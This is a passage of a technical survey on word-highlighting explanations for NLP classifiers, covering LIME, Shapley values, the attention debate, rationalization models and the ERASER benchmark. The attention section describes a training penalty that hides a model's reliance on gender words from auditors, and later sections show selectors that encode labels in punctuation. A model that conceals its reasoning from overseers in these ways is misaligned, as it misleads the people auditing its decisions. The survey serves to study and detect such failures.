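In the toy classifier, both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient is 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5 and each word scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the outputs for the review and the baseline. With an exact integral, the scores add up to this difference for any input. However, they depend on the choice of baseline, and the points between the baseline and the review don't correspond to any text a person could write.

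### LIME

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explain in *Why Should I Trust You?*, it fits a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one input. For text, this means deleting words at random, recording the classifier's probability for each altered copy, and finding the linear model g that minimises

Σ (closeness of copy z to the original) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

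where f(z) is the classifier's probability and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice, Ω limits g to at most K words with non-zero weights, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes. The remaining weights are the importance scores.

In this invented example, a classifier gives the review "This film is not good" a probability of 0.90 for "negative". The table shows the probabilities for this review and six altered copies. Each deletion halves a copy's closeness to the original.

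| Copy | Probability of "negative" | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| This film is not good | 0.90 | 1 |
| film is not good | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| This is not good | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| This film not good | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| This film is good | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| This film is not | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| This film is | 0.42 | 0.25 |

With K set to 2, the best linear model uses "not" and "good". It starts from 0.22, adds 0.58 if "not" is present and 0.08 if "good" is present. For the full sentence it predicts 0.88, close to the real 0.90. A one-word highlight would be "not".

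A real run uses far more copies but still draws them at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. In the example, if the copy "This film is not" is left out, the best fit gives "not" a weight of 0.70 and "good" a weight of −0.22, so "good" now counts as evidence against a negative label even though the classifier hasn't changed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists two further drawbacks: the linear model can differ greatly from the network, and every new input needs its own fit.

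LIME's weights also need not add up to the model's output, as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Transparent AI*. Shapley values, a method from game theory, do add up, and they average the effect of adding a word over every order in which the words could be added. If the other three words stay in place, adding "not" raises the probability by 0.28 (from 0.42 to 0.70) when "good" is still missing and by 0.70 (from 0.20 to 0.90) when "good" is already there. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.49. For "good", the two changes are −0.22 and 0.20, which average −0.01. The two values add up to 0.48, the whole difference between "This film is" and the full sentence. The number of word combinations doubles with each extra word, so exact values take too long to compute and programs have to estimate them.

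### The dispute over attention

In 2019, highlighting words by attention weight was common, and many papers presented the weights as reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that if the weights were reasons, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and NLI.

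For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the tokens of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With an LSTM encoder, attention and gradients agreed only modestly, averaging about 0.37 for long film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed better with each other than with attention. When the LSTM was replaced with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. This supports their diagnosis that the LSTM mixes words together before attention is applied.

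The second test changed a trained model's attention weights while keeping everything else fixed. Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and in many cases the prediction hardly changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering), and often found them. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasise "waste" and the alternative weights emphasise "was", but the model's output is 0.01, firmly negative, both times. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital records, where a few words strongly indicate a positive case and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

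Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first test and disputed the second. They argued that a model learns its attention layer together with its other parts, so it would not produce the weights that an experimenter inserts afterwards. The search also has a lot of freedom, because an average film review in the data has 179 tokens, the output is a single number, and Jain and Wallace ran a new search for every review. Finally, a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

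Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention at all by fixing every attention weight at the same value. The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. Shuffling the weights can't be expected to change much where equal weights work just as well, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets from their later tests.

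For a fairer version of the second test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models to copy the original's predictions while producing different attention weights. One such model matched the original's F1 score on film reviews with clearly different weights, though the weights couldn't differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without changing the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, to find out which weights would help it. The table shows its F1 scores.

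| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights carry information, since a different network performs better with them than with weights it learns itself. But a word can be useful for the task even if the LSTM didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that the alternative models should worry anyone who hopes to find the one true, faithful explanation of a prediction in attention weights.

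Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could hide a model's reasons on purpose. They chose a set of words to conceal and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the concealed words)

The penalty grows as more attention falls on those words, and λ sets its strength. In one task, the model used biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians. Most surgeons in the data were men, and Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to make gender an even better predictor. An ordinary LSTM put 50.3% of its attention on gender words such as "she" and "Mr" and was right 96.4% of the time. Training with the penalty reduced that attention to below 0.01%, and accuracy was 96.7%. An LSTM that never saw the gender words reached only 93.3%, so the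 model trained with the penalty must still have been using them.

The concealment fooled the three graduate students Pruthi and colleagues tested. The students saw 50 highlighted predictions from each of several models and were asked whether gender had influenced each one. They said yes for 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and for none of the manipulated model's. They rated the manipulated model's highlights 2.67 out of 4 for showing what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary model's.

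In a task where the label depended entirely on gender pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set a manipulated LSTM's attention on the pronouns to exactly zero. It still got over 99% of the answers right because it had already passed the information to neighbouring positions. A simpler model without connections between positions dropped to about 50% in the same test. Before its attention on the pronouns was set to zero, this model had made up for the tiny weights by making the pronoun embeddings much larger.

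Together, the experiments support the claim that a large attention weight isn't by itself evidence that the model relied on the word, but not the broader claim that attention is never an explanation. Pruthi and colleagues' result is the most worrying for an auditor who receives a model from someone else, because it involves weights that a working model actually produces. It doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a simpler objection for anyone who just wants the important words, which is that gradients and similar methods, unlike attention, were designed to find them. DeYoung and colleagues included all three kinds of score in their comparison for ERASER.

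### Pairs of words and phrases

In the review "This film is not good", leave-one-out gives "good" a score of 0.20, LIME gives it 0.08 and the Shapley value is −0.01, all for the same classifier. The scores differ because "good" makes the review less negative when "not" is missing and more negative when "not" is present. A single score can't show these two effects separately, and a reader who sees only "not" highlighted can't tell that the two words interact.

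The problem is worse in tasks with two texts, such as NLI and fact-checking, where the label depends on how one text relates to the other. In one of Sun's fact-checking examples, single-word highlighting might mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA" without showing that "Rodney" in the claim matches "Rodney" in the evidence. A *token-pair* highlight scores each combination of a word from the first text and a word from the second, and would mark the two occurrences as a pair. A *span-pair* highlight links phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County".

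To get token pairs from Shapley values, Sun computed each word's value using only word combinations that contain the other word, then averaged the two values. To get span pairs, Sun linked the words in a network, using the token pair scores as link strengths, and applied the Louvain algorithm to find groups with strong internal links. Neighbouring words in the same group form a phrase, and a span pair's score is the average of the token pair scores inside it.

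Sun then compared the three kinds of highlight for two models, BERT and BART, on SNLI and FEVER, starting from Shapley values, attention or gradient-based scores. This made 12 comparisons. Phrases contain more words than single tokens, so they would have an unfair advantage in tests that remove the highlighted text. Sun therefore counted the distinct words in each input's top span pairs and allowed the other two kinds of highlight the same number.

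Single words were the most comprehensive highlights in seven of the 12 comparisons, and token pairs were in the other five. Span pairs did best on sufficiency, coming first in seven comparisons, although on FEVER both kinds of pair often failed to beat randomly chosen words. Span pairs also came first in nine of 12 comparisons of how well a highlight helps a second model predict the first model's answers. They raised the second model's F1 score by up to 7.9 points, but single words raised it by 8.3 in the same setting.

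The other side of the trade-off is agreement with people. For BERT on SNLI, span pairs computed from attention scored 57.4% for matching the pairs that annotators had marked, compared with 37.0% for token pairs and 33.8% for random span pairs. Span pairs computed from Shapley values scored only 30.2%, below the random ones. When Sun ignored the pairing and checked only which words were marked, the three kinds of attention-based highlight scored between 77.6% and 79.6%, barely above random choices at 75.0% to 77.0%. On SNLI, span pairs therefore seem to be better at matching up the right phrases but hardly better at finding the right words.

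Sun attributes the low comprehensiveness of span pairs to words in the phrases that add meaning for a reader but don't affect the prediction. In "the most populous county in the USA", the two occurrences of "the" use up part of the word allowance, but removing them probably doesn't affect the prediction. People also mark whole phrases, so some of the conflict between comprehensiveness and human agreement may come from the format of the highlights. A method could perhaps reduce it by scoring the important words inside each phrase separately.

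### Large generative models

BERT and BART are small by current standards, and the classifiers in Sun's comparison return one label. A large generative model produces its answer token by token, so each output token can have its own importance scores over a prompt that may be many pages long. Palikhe and colleagues list attribution methods adapted to such models, including the 2023 models Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

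Sun tested four attribution methods on five language models, using questions where the source of the answer was known. In one example, a model would answer "Havana" from memory, but the prompt contains a document that points to "Accra". If the model answers "Accra", it must have used the document, and a good highlight should rank that word first. Other prompts added an irrelevant document or a second document with a competing answer.

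Integrated gradients were of little use for tracing the answers. All four methods became less accurate as the documents got longer, and a document's position in the prompt biased all of them. Sun's own method, MechLight, was the best in most cases. It marks words using an attention head that carries information from the documents to the answer. Attention can evidently help when a researcher chooses a head for its role in the model, although Sun warns that one head may not capture everything that led to the answer. Sun also cites attribution methods for large models that two other groups published in 2026, and considers the problems unsolved.

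## Models that select a highlight before predicting

Attribution methods explain a classifier already trained on whole texts. A *select-then-predict model* instead makes choosing the highlight part of the classifier. One network, the selector, chooses words from the text, and a second network, the predictor, receives only those words and returns the label. The design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, in which Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola also set out the conditions of compactness and sufficiency.

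### The objective

Lei and colleagues used reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where people rate a beer's appearance, smell and other qualities separately. One reviewer describes "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and gives the appearance five stars, so a highlight for that rating should contain the phrase. The networks learn from the reviews and ratings, without any human highlights.

For each word, the selector computes the probability of keeping it. It then draws a *mask* z, in which zₜ is 1 if word t stays and 0 if it goes. If f(z, x) is the predictor's rating from the remaining words of text x, and y is the writer's own rating on a scale from 0 to 1, the mask costs

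cost(z, x, y) = (f(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The squared term is the prediction error. The λ₁ term counts the words in the highlight, and the λ₂ term counts switches between kept and hidden words, which penalises scattered highlights. The six words about the beer's colour form one block with a switch at each end, while six isolated words would have 12 switches. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the block's penalty is 10λ₁ and the isolated words' penalty is 30λ₁.

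Training adjusts both networks to minimise the expected cost, added up over all the training texts:

minimise Σ E[cost(z, x, y)], with z drawn from the selector's probabilities p(z | x)

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because a beer review of average length, 145 words, has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, a 44-digit number. Following the gradient, the usual shortcut, also fails because each word is either in the mask or out of it. Raising a word's probability of being selected from 0.60 to 0.61 usually leaves the drawn mask, and therefore the prediction error, unchanged.

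Lei and colleagues therefore drew a few masks at a time and estimated the selector's gradient from their costs, a technique called REINFORCE:

gradient ≈ average of cost(z, x, y) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

Here θ stands for the selector's learned values. Moving θ against this gradient makes masks with low loss more likely relative to masks with high loss. But each mask gets a single loss, so a useless word can become more likely to be selected because it shared a mask with useful words. This makes training erratic. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) later tested this method with five random seeds on the same set of film-review sentences, and the F1 scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.83.

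When the method works, it finds the right part of the text. For appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6% of words chosen by attention weight. People marked whole sentences, though, so even a comma from the right sentence counts as correct.

### Two other ways to train

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, made the mask differentiable by allowing values between 0 and 1. The selector outputs two numbers, a and b, for each word. The program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

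k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

z = min(1, max(0, t))

With a and b both at 0.5, a draw of u = 0.1 gives t = −0.06, which becomes a mask value of exactly 0. A draw of 0.9 gives 1.08, which becomes exactly 1, and a draw of 0.5 gives about 0.58. All the randomness is in u, so the gradient can pass through the formulas to a and b. The expected number of selected words also has an exact formula, so researchers can set a target such as 10% of the text.

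For palate, 89.8% of the words this method selected were in the right sentences, compared with 80.5% for Bastings and colleagues' own version of the 2016 model. The drawback is that the method selects some words only partly. A word with a mask value of 0.58 reaches the predictor at 58% of its strength, which an ordinary highlight doesn't show.

Jain and colleagues avoided the problem by training the stages separately, in a method they call FRESH. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score each token by attention or gradients. They then keep the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text. Finally, they train a new classifier that receives only these extracts. Because the scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, the dispute over attention doesn't matter here, but the highlight explains only the new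 classifier.

The table shows the best F1 score for each method.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Full text | 2016 model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses little accuracy on the longer texts, but in the film reviews even a random passage is often sufficient to identify the label. People who read only FRESH's passages identified 92% of the labels correctly, and people who read random passages of the same length identified 84%.

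### What the highlight guarantees

The guarantee is that the predictor used nothing outside the highlight. It holds however complex the predictor is, and no attribution method offers it.

However, it covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole text, so a hidden word can still change the label by changing which words the selector keeps. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. That is true of the predictor's step but not of the whole model. Jain and colleagues are more careful and acknowledge that their method can't readily show why it selected a particular highlight or how the classifier uses that highlight.

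The objective also does not require the selected words to carry their ordinary meaning. If every beer review contains both commas and full stops, the selector could keep one full stop when a review is positive and one comma when it is negative. The two reviews below are invented, and the penalties again use λ₂ = 2λ₁.

| Review | Label | Meaningful highlight | Penalty | Coded highlight | Penalty |
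|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thick lacing , huge tan head . | Positive | huge tan head | 7λ₁ | . | 3λ₁ |
| no head , looks pretty gross . | Negative | pretty gross | 6λ₁ | , | 5λ₁ |

The predictor only has to learn that a full stop means "positive" and a comma means "negative". It will then be right every time, and the coded highlights are penalized less than meaningful ones. They are short and sufficient, and the guarantee holds because the predictor used only a punctuation mark. But the mark itself contains no information about the beer. The selector conveys the label through its choice of mark, which it can make only if it has already classified the review from the full text.

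### Degeneration and the complement predictor

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) call this failure *degeneration* in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They point out that the selector can also encode the label in the position of the words it keeps, for example by keeping the first word for one label and the last word for the other.

They also looked for the failure in practice. They trained the 2016 model on passages about a beer's appearance, with strict limits on the highlight's length, and found that it tended to select colour words. For a positive review that mentions a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it selected only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these passages begin with the colour, so the selector could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. The evidence is only suggestive, because drinkers may really prefer some colours. But the model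 was right only 76.4% of the time on new reviews, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full passage.

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is a third network, the *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the words left out of the highlight. If the highlight is just a full stop, "pretty gross" is still among the remaining words and the complement predictor will do well. The selector then incurs an extra penalty:

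penalty = max(Lₚ − L_c + h, 0)

Lₚ is the predictor's error, L_c is the complement predictor's error, and h is the gap the researcher requires between them. If h = 0.5, the punctuation code might give a predictor error of 0.05 and a complement error of 0.10, for a penalty of 0.45. If the highlight contains "pretty gross" instead, the complement predictor has to guess, and its error might rise to 0.65. With a predictor error of 0.10, the penalty is then zero.

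Yu and colleagues tested this on the 2016 model and on their own selector, which predicts the label from the full text and then uses that prediction to choose the words. Such a selector tends to be more accurate, but it also makes a code easier to form because it has already predicted the label when it chooses the words. These are the results for beer appearance, where a classifier that reads the full text is right 87.1% of the time.

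| Model | Accuracy from the highlight | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 model with complement predictor | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-first selector | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-first selector with complement predictor | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Without the complement predictor, the label-first selector left nearly all the evidence outside the highlight. Adding the complement predictor helped a great deal, but the resulting 73.6% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty also forces only the selector to put the evidence into the highlight. It can't force the predictor that reads the highlight to use that evidence. For example, a highlight of "pretty gross" plus a comma would satisfy the penalty even if that predictor relied only on the comma.

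### How these highlights mislead readers

Jacovi and Goldberg call a highlight that carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect a *Trojan explanation*. To test whether existing models could be producing them, they trained a separate network to predict a model's label from the mask alone, a string of ones and zeros with no words. The network predicted the 2016 model's label correctly 69.1% of the time on film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% on four news topics (chance is 25%). For FRESH, its accuracy was 54.2% and 35.4%, so separate training doesn't remove the signal completely.

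As they say, this doesn't prove that the predictor uses the pattern. The pattern may also have an innocent cause, such as critics putting praise and complaints in different parts of a review. The test does show that the information is available to the predictor and that nothing in the design prevents its use.

The selector can also mislead without a code. In their example of the review about Iran, the selector classifies the text as negative because of the country's name but highlights "disappointed". The predictor can learn to treat this word as strong evidence, even though people also write "not disappointed", because it learns only from the cases it receives. Suppose that 100 reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. If the selector highlights the word only in 50 reviews that it has already classified as negative, and 45 of these really are, the predictor learns that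 "disappointed" means a negative review 90% of the time, rather than 60%. The selector's classification, which the reader can't see, has made the word stronger evidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the problem to what people assume about a highlight. They may take it for a summary, made before the decision and containing whatever mattered to it, or for evidence for a decision already made. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither. For example, a reviewer might write at length that a plastic book holder is sturdy but overpriced, and the model might highlight only "nice" and predict "positive". A customer who thinks sturdiness shouldn't have counted can't check whether it did, because it may have influenced the selector's choice of "nice".

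They propose reversing the order in *predict-select-verify*. The predictor first labels the full text, the selector then looks for words that support that label, and a final check confirms that the predictor gives the same label from those words alone. The selector can't influence a decision the predictor has already made, and accuracy doesn't fall. However, this gives up the guarantee that makes select-then-predict models attractive, that the predictor used only the highlighted words. It may have used any word in the text, and the highlight shows only that certain words would have been enough for the same label. This is a weaker claim, but someone disputing a decision can understand it correctly.

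### Attempts to prevent codes since 2022

Accuracy does not reveal degeneration. *FR* (2022) demonstrates this by starting from selectors deliberately skewed to cause it. With a mild skew, the standard model was right 87.2% of the time on beer palate, and its highlights scored 43.9 out of 100 for overlap with human ones. With a strong skew, accuracy was 87.6% but the overlap was only 8.8. *FR* addresses this by making the selector and predictor share the part of the network that processes the text, which kept the overlap at 51.0 with the same strong skew.

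Even so, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that such fixes can still fail. In one of their examples, a positive review of a beer's appearance, the standard model highlights only a full stop. They say they picked this example deliberately, so it shows that the punctuation code can arise in a trained model but not how often it does.

They also trained a selector with no incentive to help the predictor, so it kept a random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real evidence. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the training reviews. Whether or not it did, high training accuracy can reward a selector for meaningless choices.

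Liu and colleagues add an "attacker", a network that learns to pick words from a review that lead the predictor to the wrong label. If a full stop has come to mean "positive", the attacker can pick one from a negative review. The predictor is then trained to answer 0.5 whenever it receives the attacker's words. If it receives ten full stops from positive reviews, with a target of 1, and ten from the attacker, with a target of 0.5, its best answer to a full stop is 0.75. "Delicious" appears in far fewer negative reviews. If the attacker finds one for every ten from positive reviews, the best answer to that word is about 0.95, so the selector does better by choosing "delicious". The earlier *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) relies on a similar principle, since a rival selector working from texts of the opposite class can easily imitate a punctuation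 code.

The attacker usually fooled the standard model. After the extra training, the attacker succeeded only about half the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Overlap with human highlights rose by between 0.9 and 9.0 points across all nine beer settings. These results come from single runs with one random seed, and when Liu and colleagues combined their method with FR's and used BERT, overlap was still only between 33.3 and 40.5. Low overlap doesn't prove that the models are using a code. The results suggest that the extra training reduces the failure, but they are far from ruling it out.

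The beer reviews are now hard to obtain. According to Stanford's *Web data* page for the corpus, they are no longer available, at BeerAdvocate's request. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) offers a replacement that combines the film reviews with human highlights and a larger collection that has no highlights. Liu and colleagues still used the beer reviews two years later, so their results can be compared with earlier ones but are harder for newcomers to check.

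Select-then-predict models remain in use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) adds *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs, and draws its masks with Gumbel-Softmax, which also lets the gradient reach the selector. Its highlight-extraction objective still combines prediction error with a penalty on length, and a selector that used punctuation marks as a code for the label would keep both low.

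## The ERASER benchmark and its scores

In the 2010s, each group that proposed a way to highlight text tended to test it on its own data with its own measure. Lei and colleagues counted how many selected words fell in the right sentences of beer reviews, while Jain and Wallace compared rankings of tokens. Such results couldn't show which highlights were better, so DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) to compare methods on the same terms. It puts seven existing datasets into one format and adds two groups of scores, one for agreement with people and one for faithfulness. The work first appeared in 2019, and the group presented it at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

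ERASER follows the example of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks whose shared rankings had encouraged rapid progress. But its creators were wary of producing a ranking themselves. They prefer to call the leaderboard a "results board" and don't favour any one score. They also published the test sets, which benchmarks often keep hidden, partly because they didn't consider the choice of scores settled.

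### Seven datasets in one format

Every item in ERASER has one or more texts, a gold label and a human highlight, and some also have a question or a claim. Input length varies widely across the datasets. An average e-SNLI item has 16 tokens, while an average clinical trial report in Evidence Inference has 4,761, more than nine times BERT's input limit.

| Dataset | Training items | Test items | Average tokens | Comprehensive highlights for testing |
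|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 7,958 | 959 | 4,761 | Newly collected for part of the test set |
| BoolQ | 6,363 | 2,817 | 3,583 | Newly collected for part of the test set |
| Film reviews | 1,600 | 200 | 774 | Newly collected for the whole test set |
| FEVER | 97,957 | 6,111 | 327 | Original highlights treated as comprehensive |
| MultiRC | 24,029 | 4,848 | 303 | Original highlights treated as comprehensive |
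| CoS-E | 8,733 | 1,092 | 28 | Original highlights treated as comprehensive |
| e-SNLI | 549,309 | 9,807 | 16 | Original highlights treated as comprehensive |

The new highlights cover all 200 film reviews in the test set, 199 BoolQ articles and 152 Evidence Inference test items. DeYoung and colleagues regard the original highlights in the other four datasets as "more or less" comprehensive, but this is doubtful for e-SNLI because of its highlighting rules.

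The e-SNLI figure in the table differs from the one in ERASER's main overview, which gives 911,938 training items. DeYoung and colleagues explain in an appendix that the overview counts unique documents, with each pair's premise and hypothesis stored as separate documents. The 549,309 training pairs would need 1,098,618 documents if every sentence were different, but a sentence that occurs in several pairs counts only once.

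Some of the other datasets also differ from their originals. BoolQ's creators hadn't kept the Wikipedia articles behind its questions, so DeYoung and colleagues searched a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the closest matching paragraphs and dropped questions without a good match. They removed FEVER claims with support in more than one document, which leaves out cases where a checker has to combine sources. They also kept the training and test texts apart, except in BoolQ, where some articles occur in both the training and validation sets. Results on ERASER's version of a dataset are therefore not always comparable with results on the original.

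### Scores for agreement with people

Requiring a model to mark exactly the same words as a person would be too harsh, since one extra token would count as a complete failure. DeYoung and colleagues therefore borrowed *intersection over union* (IOU) from computer vision, where researchers use it to compare the boxes that people and programs draw around objects. The IOU of two marked passages is the number of tokens they share divided by the number in at least one of them.

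Suppose a review contains the sentence "The acting is really quite superb throughout". A person marks the four tokens "really quite superb throughout", and a model marks the five tokens "acting is really quite superb". They share three tokens and cover six between them:

IOU = 3 / 6 = 0.5

ERASER counts a model's passage as a match only if its IOU with a human passage exceeds 0.5, so this one just misses. The *IOU F1* score combines precision (the share of the model's passages that match) with recall (the share of the human passages that the model found). If a model marks eight passages in a review, a person marks ten, and four match, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.40 and IOU F1 is 0.44.

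*Token F1* ignores passages and counts single tokens. In the sentence about the acting, three of the model's five tokens are right, and it found three of the person's four:

precision = 3 / 5 = 0.60

recall = 3 / 4 = 0.75

token F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The highlight gets no credit under IOU F1 but a respectable token F1. If the model had left out "acting", the IOU would have been 3 / 5, or 0.6, and the passage would have matched, while token F1 would have risen only to 0.75. A model's two scores can therefore differ widely. On the film reviews, one version of Lei and colleagues' model got a token F1 of 0.322 but an IOU F1 of 0.012. It must have marked many of the right words while matching few of the passages.

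Attribution methods give every token a score, so using either measure would require choosing a cut-off for the highlight. *AUPRC*, the area under the precision–recall curve, avoids this choice by combining the results from every possible cut-off. Suppose a person marked two of five tokens, and a method ranks them first and third. Highlighting only the top token gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. Adding the second lowers precision to 0.5 and leaves recall unchanged. Adding the third raises precision to 0.67 and recall to 1. The area is the sum of each gain in recall multiplied by the precision at that point, which is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. A method that ranked the two marked tokens first and second would score 1.

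The same AUPRC can be good on one dataset and poor on another, because ranking tokens at random gives a precision close to the share of tokens that people marked, whatever the cut-off. A score of 0.20 is therefore no better than chance on FEVER, where people marked about a fifth of the text, but would be excellent on Evidence Inference, where they marked little more than 1%.

### Scores for faithfulness

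ERASER's other scores leave the human highlights out and test the model directly. An experimenter runs the model on the full text x, on the text without the highlight r, and on the highlight alone. If m is the probability of the label the model predicted from the full text, the two scores are:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative. The probability is 0.35 with the highlighted words removed and 0.80 with only those words kept. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Both scores are good, because removing the highlighted words lowers the probability a lot, while keeping only those words lowers it little. Later researchers have often changed the name "sufficiency", which is awkward for a score that falls as a highlight becomes more sufficient.

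Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be negative. A comprehensiveness of −0.05 means the model became more confident in its original prediction when the words that supposedly explain it were removed. Both scores use the predicted label rather than the gold label, so they also apply to wrong predictions.

In a plain-language summary for Salesforce, DeYoung and colleagues describe sufficiency as how much the model used the highlight to make its prediction. That is more than the formula measures, because a word can be enough to produce a prediction that doesn't depend on it.

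The length of a highlight affects both scores. If the highlight is the entire text, sufficiency is 0, and comprehensiveness compares the full text with an empty one. Both scores can look excellent even though the highlight explains nothing. To compare methods fairly, DeYoung and colleagues first took as many top-scoring tokens from each method as the average human highlight in the dataset contains.

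Any single length is still somewhat arbitrary, so ERASER repeats the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. The table shows invented numbers for a 200-token review whose full text again gets a probability of 0.90.

| Share of tokens | Number | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
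| 1% | 2 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 40 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Average | | | 0.37 | | 0.25 |

DeYoung and colleagues call these averages the "Area Over the Perturbation Curve", or AOPC. Their published formula differs slightly from a plain average because it starts at step 0 and divides by six instead of five. If step 0 stands for deleting nothing, it adds zero to the sum, and comprehensiveness in the example is 0.31 instead of 0.37. This doesn't change which of two methods ranks higher, but it matters when comparing numbers from two papers.

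Percentages also work badly for short texts. In an e-SNLI item of 16 tokens, 1% is less than a fifth of a token and 5% is less than one. If a program rounds up, both steps delete the same token, which then counts twice in the average. The toolkit ferret, which computes such scores, skips a step if it selects the same tokens as the previous one. This fix is sensible, but it gives a different score from a program that keeps all five steps.

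### Where select-then-predict training collapsed

DeYoung and colleagues ran several simple models as baselines for later research. For models that select words and then predict from only those words, they report just accuracy and agreement with human highlights, because they consider the selected words faithful by construction. That guarantee covers only the predictor, not the part of the model that selects the words.

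They trained two versions of Lei and colleagues' 2016 design, one on gold labels only and one on human highlights as well. They compared both with a *BERT-to-BERT* pipeline, in which one BERT model learns from human highlights which text to select and a second learns to predict the label from that selection. In each cell below, the first number is the label prediction score (accuracy for CoS-E, F1 averaged over the labels for the other datasets), and the second is token F1 against human highlights.

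| Dataset | 2016 design, labels only | 2016 design, with human highlights | BERT-to-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.708 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 / 0.000 | 0.381 / 0.000 | 0.544 / 0.134 |
| Film reviews | 0.920 / 0.322 | 0.914 / 0.285 | 0.860 / 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.718 / 0.000 | 0.719 / 0.234 | 0.877 / 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 / 0.000 | 0.655 / 0.456 | 0.633 / 0.412 |
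| CoS-E | 0.476 / 0.000 | 0.477 / 0.331 | 0.344 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 / 0.379 | 0.917 / 0.692 | 0.733 / 0.701 |

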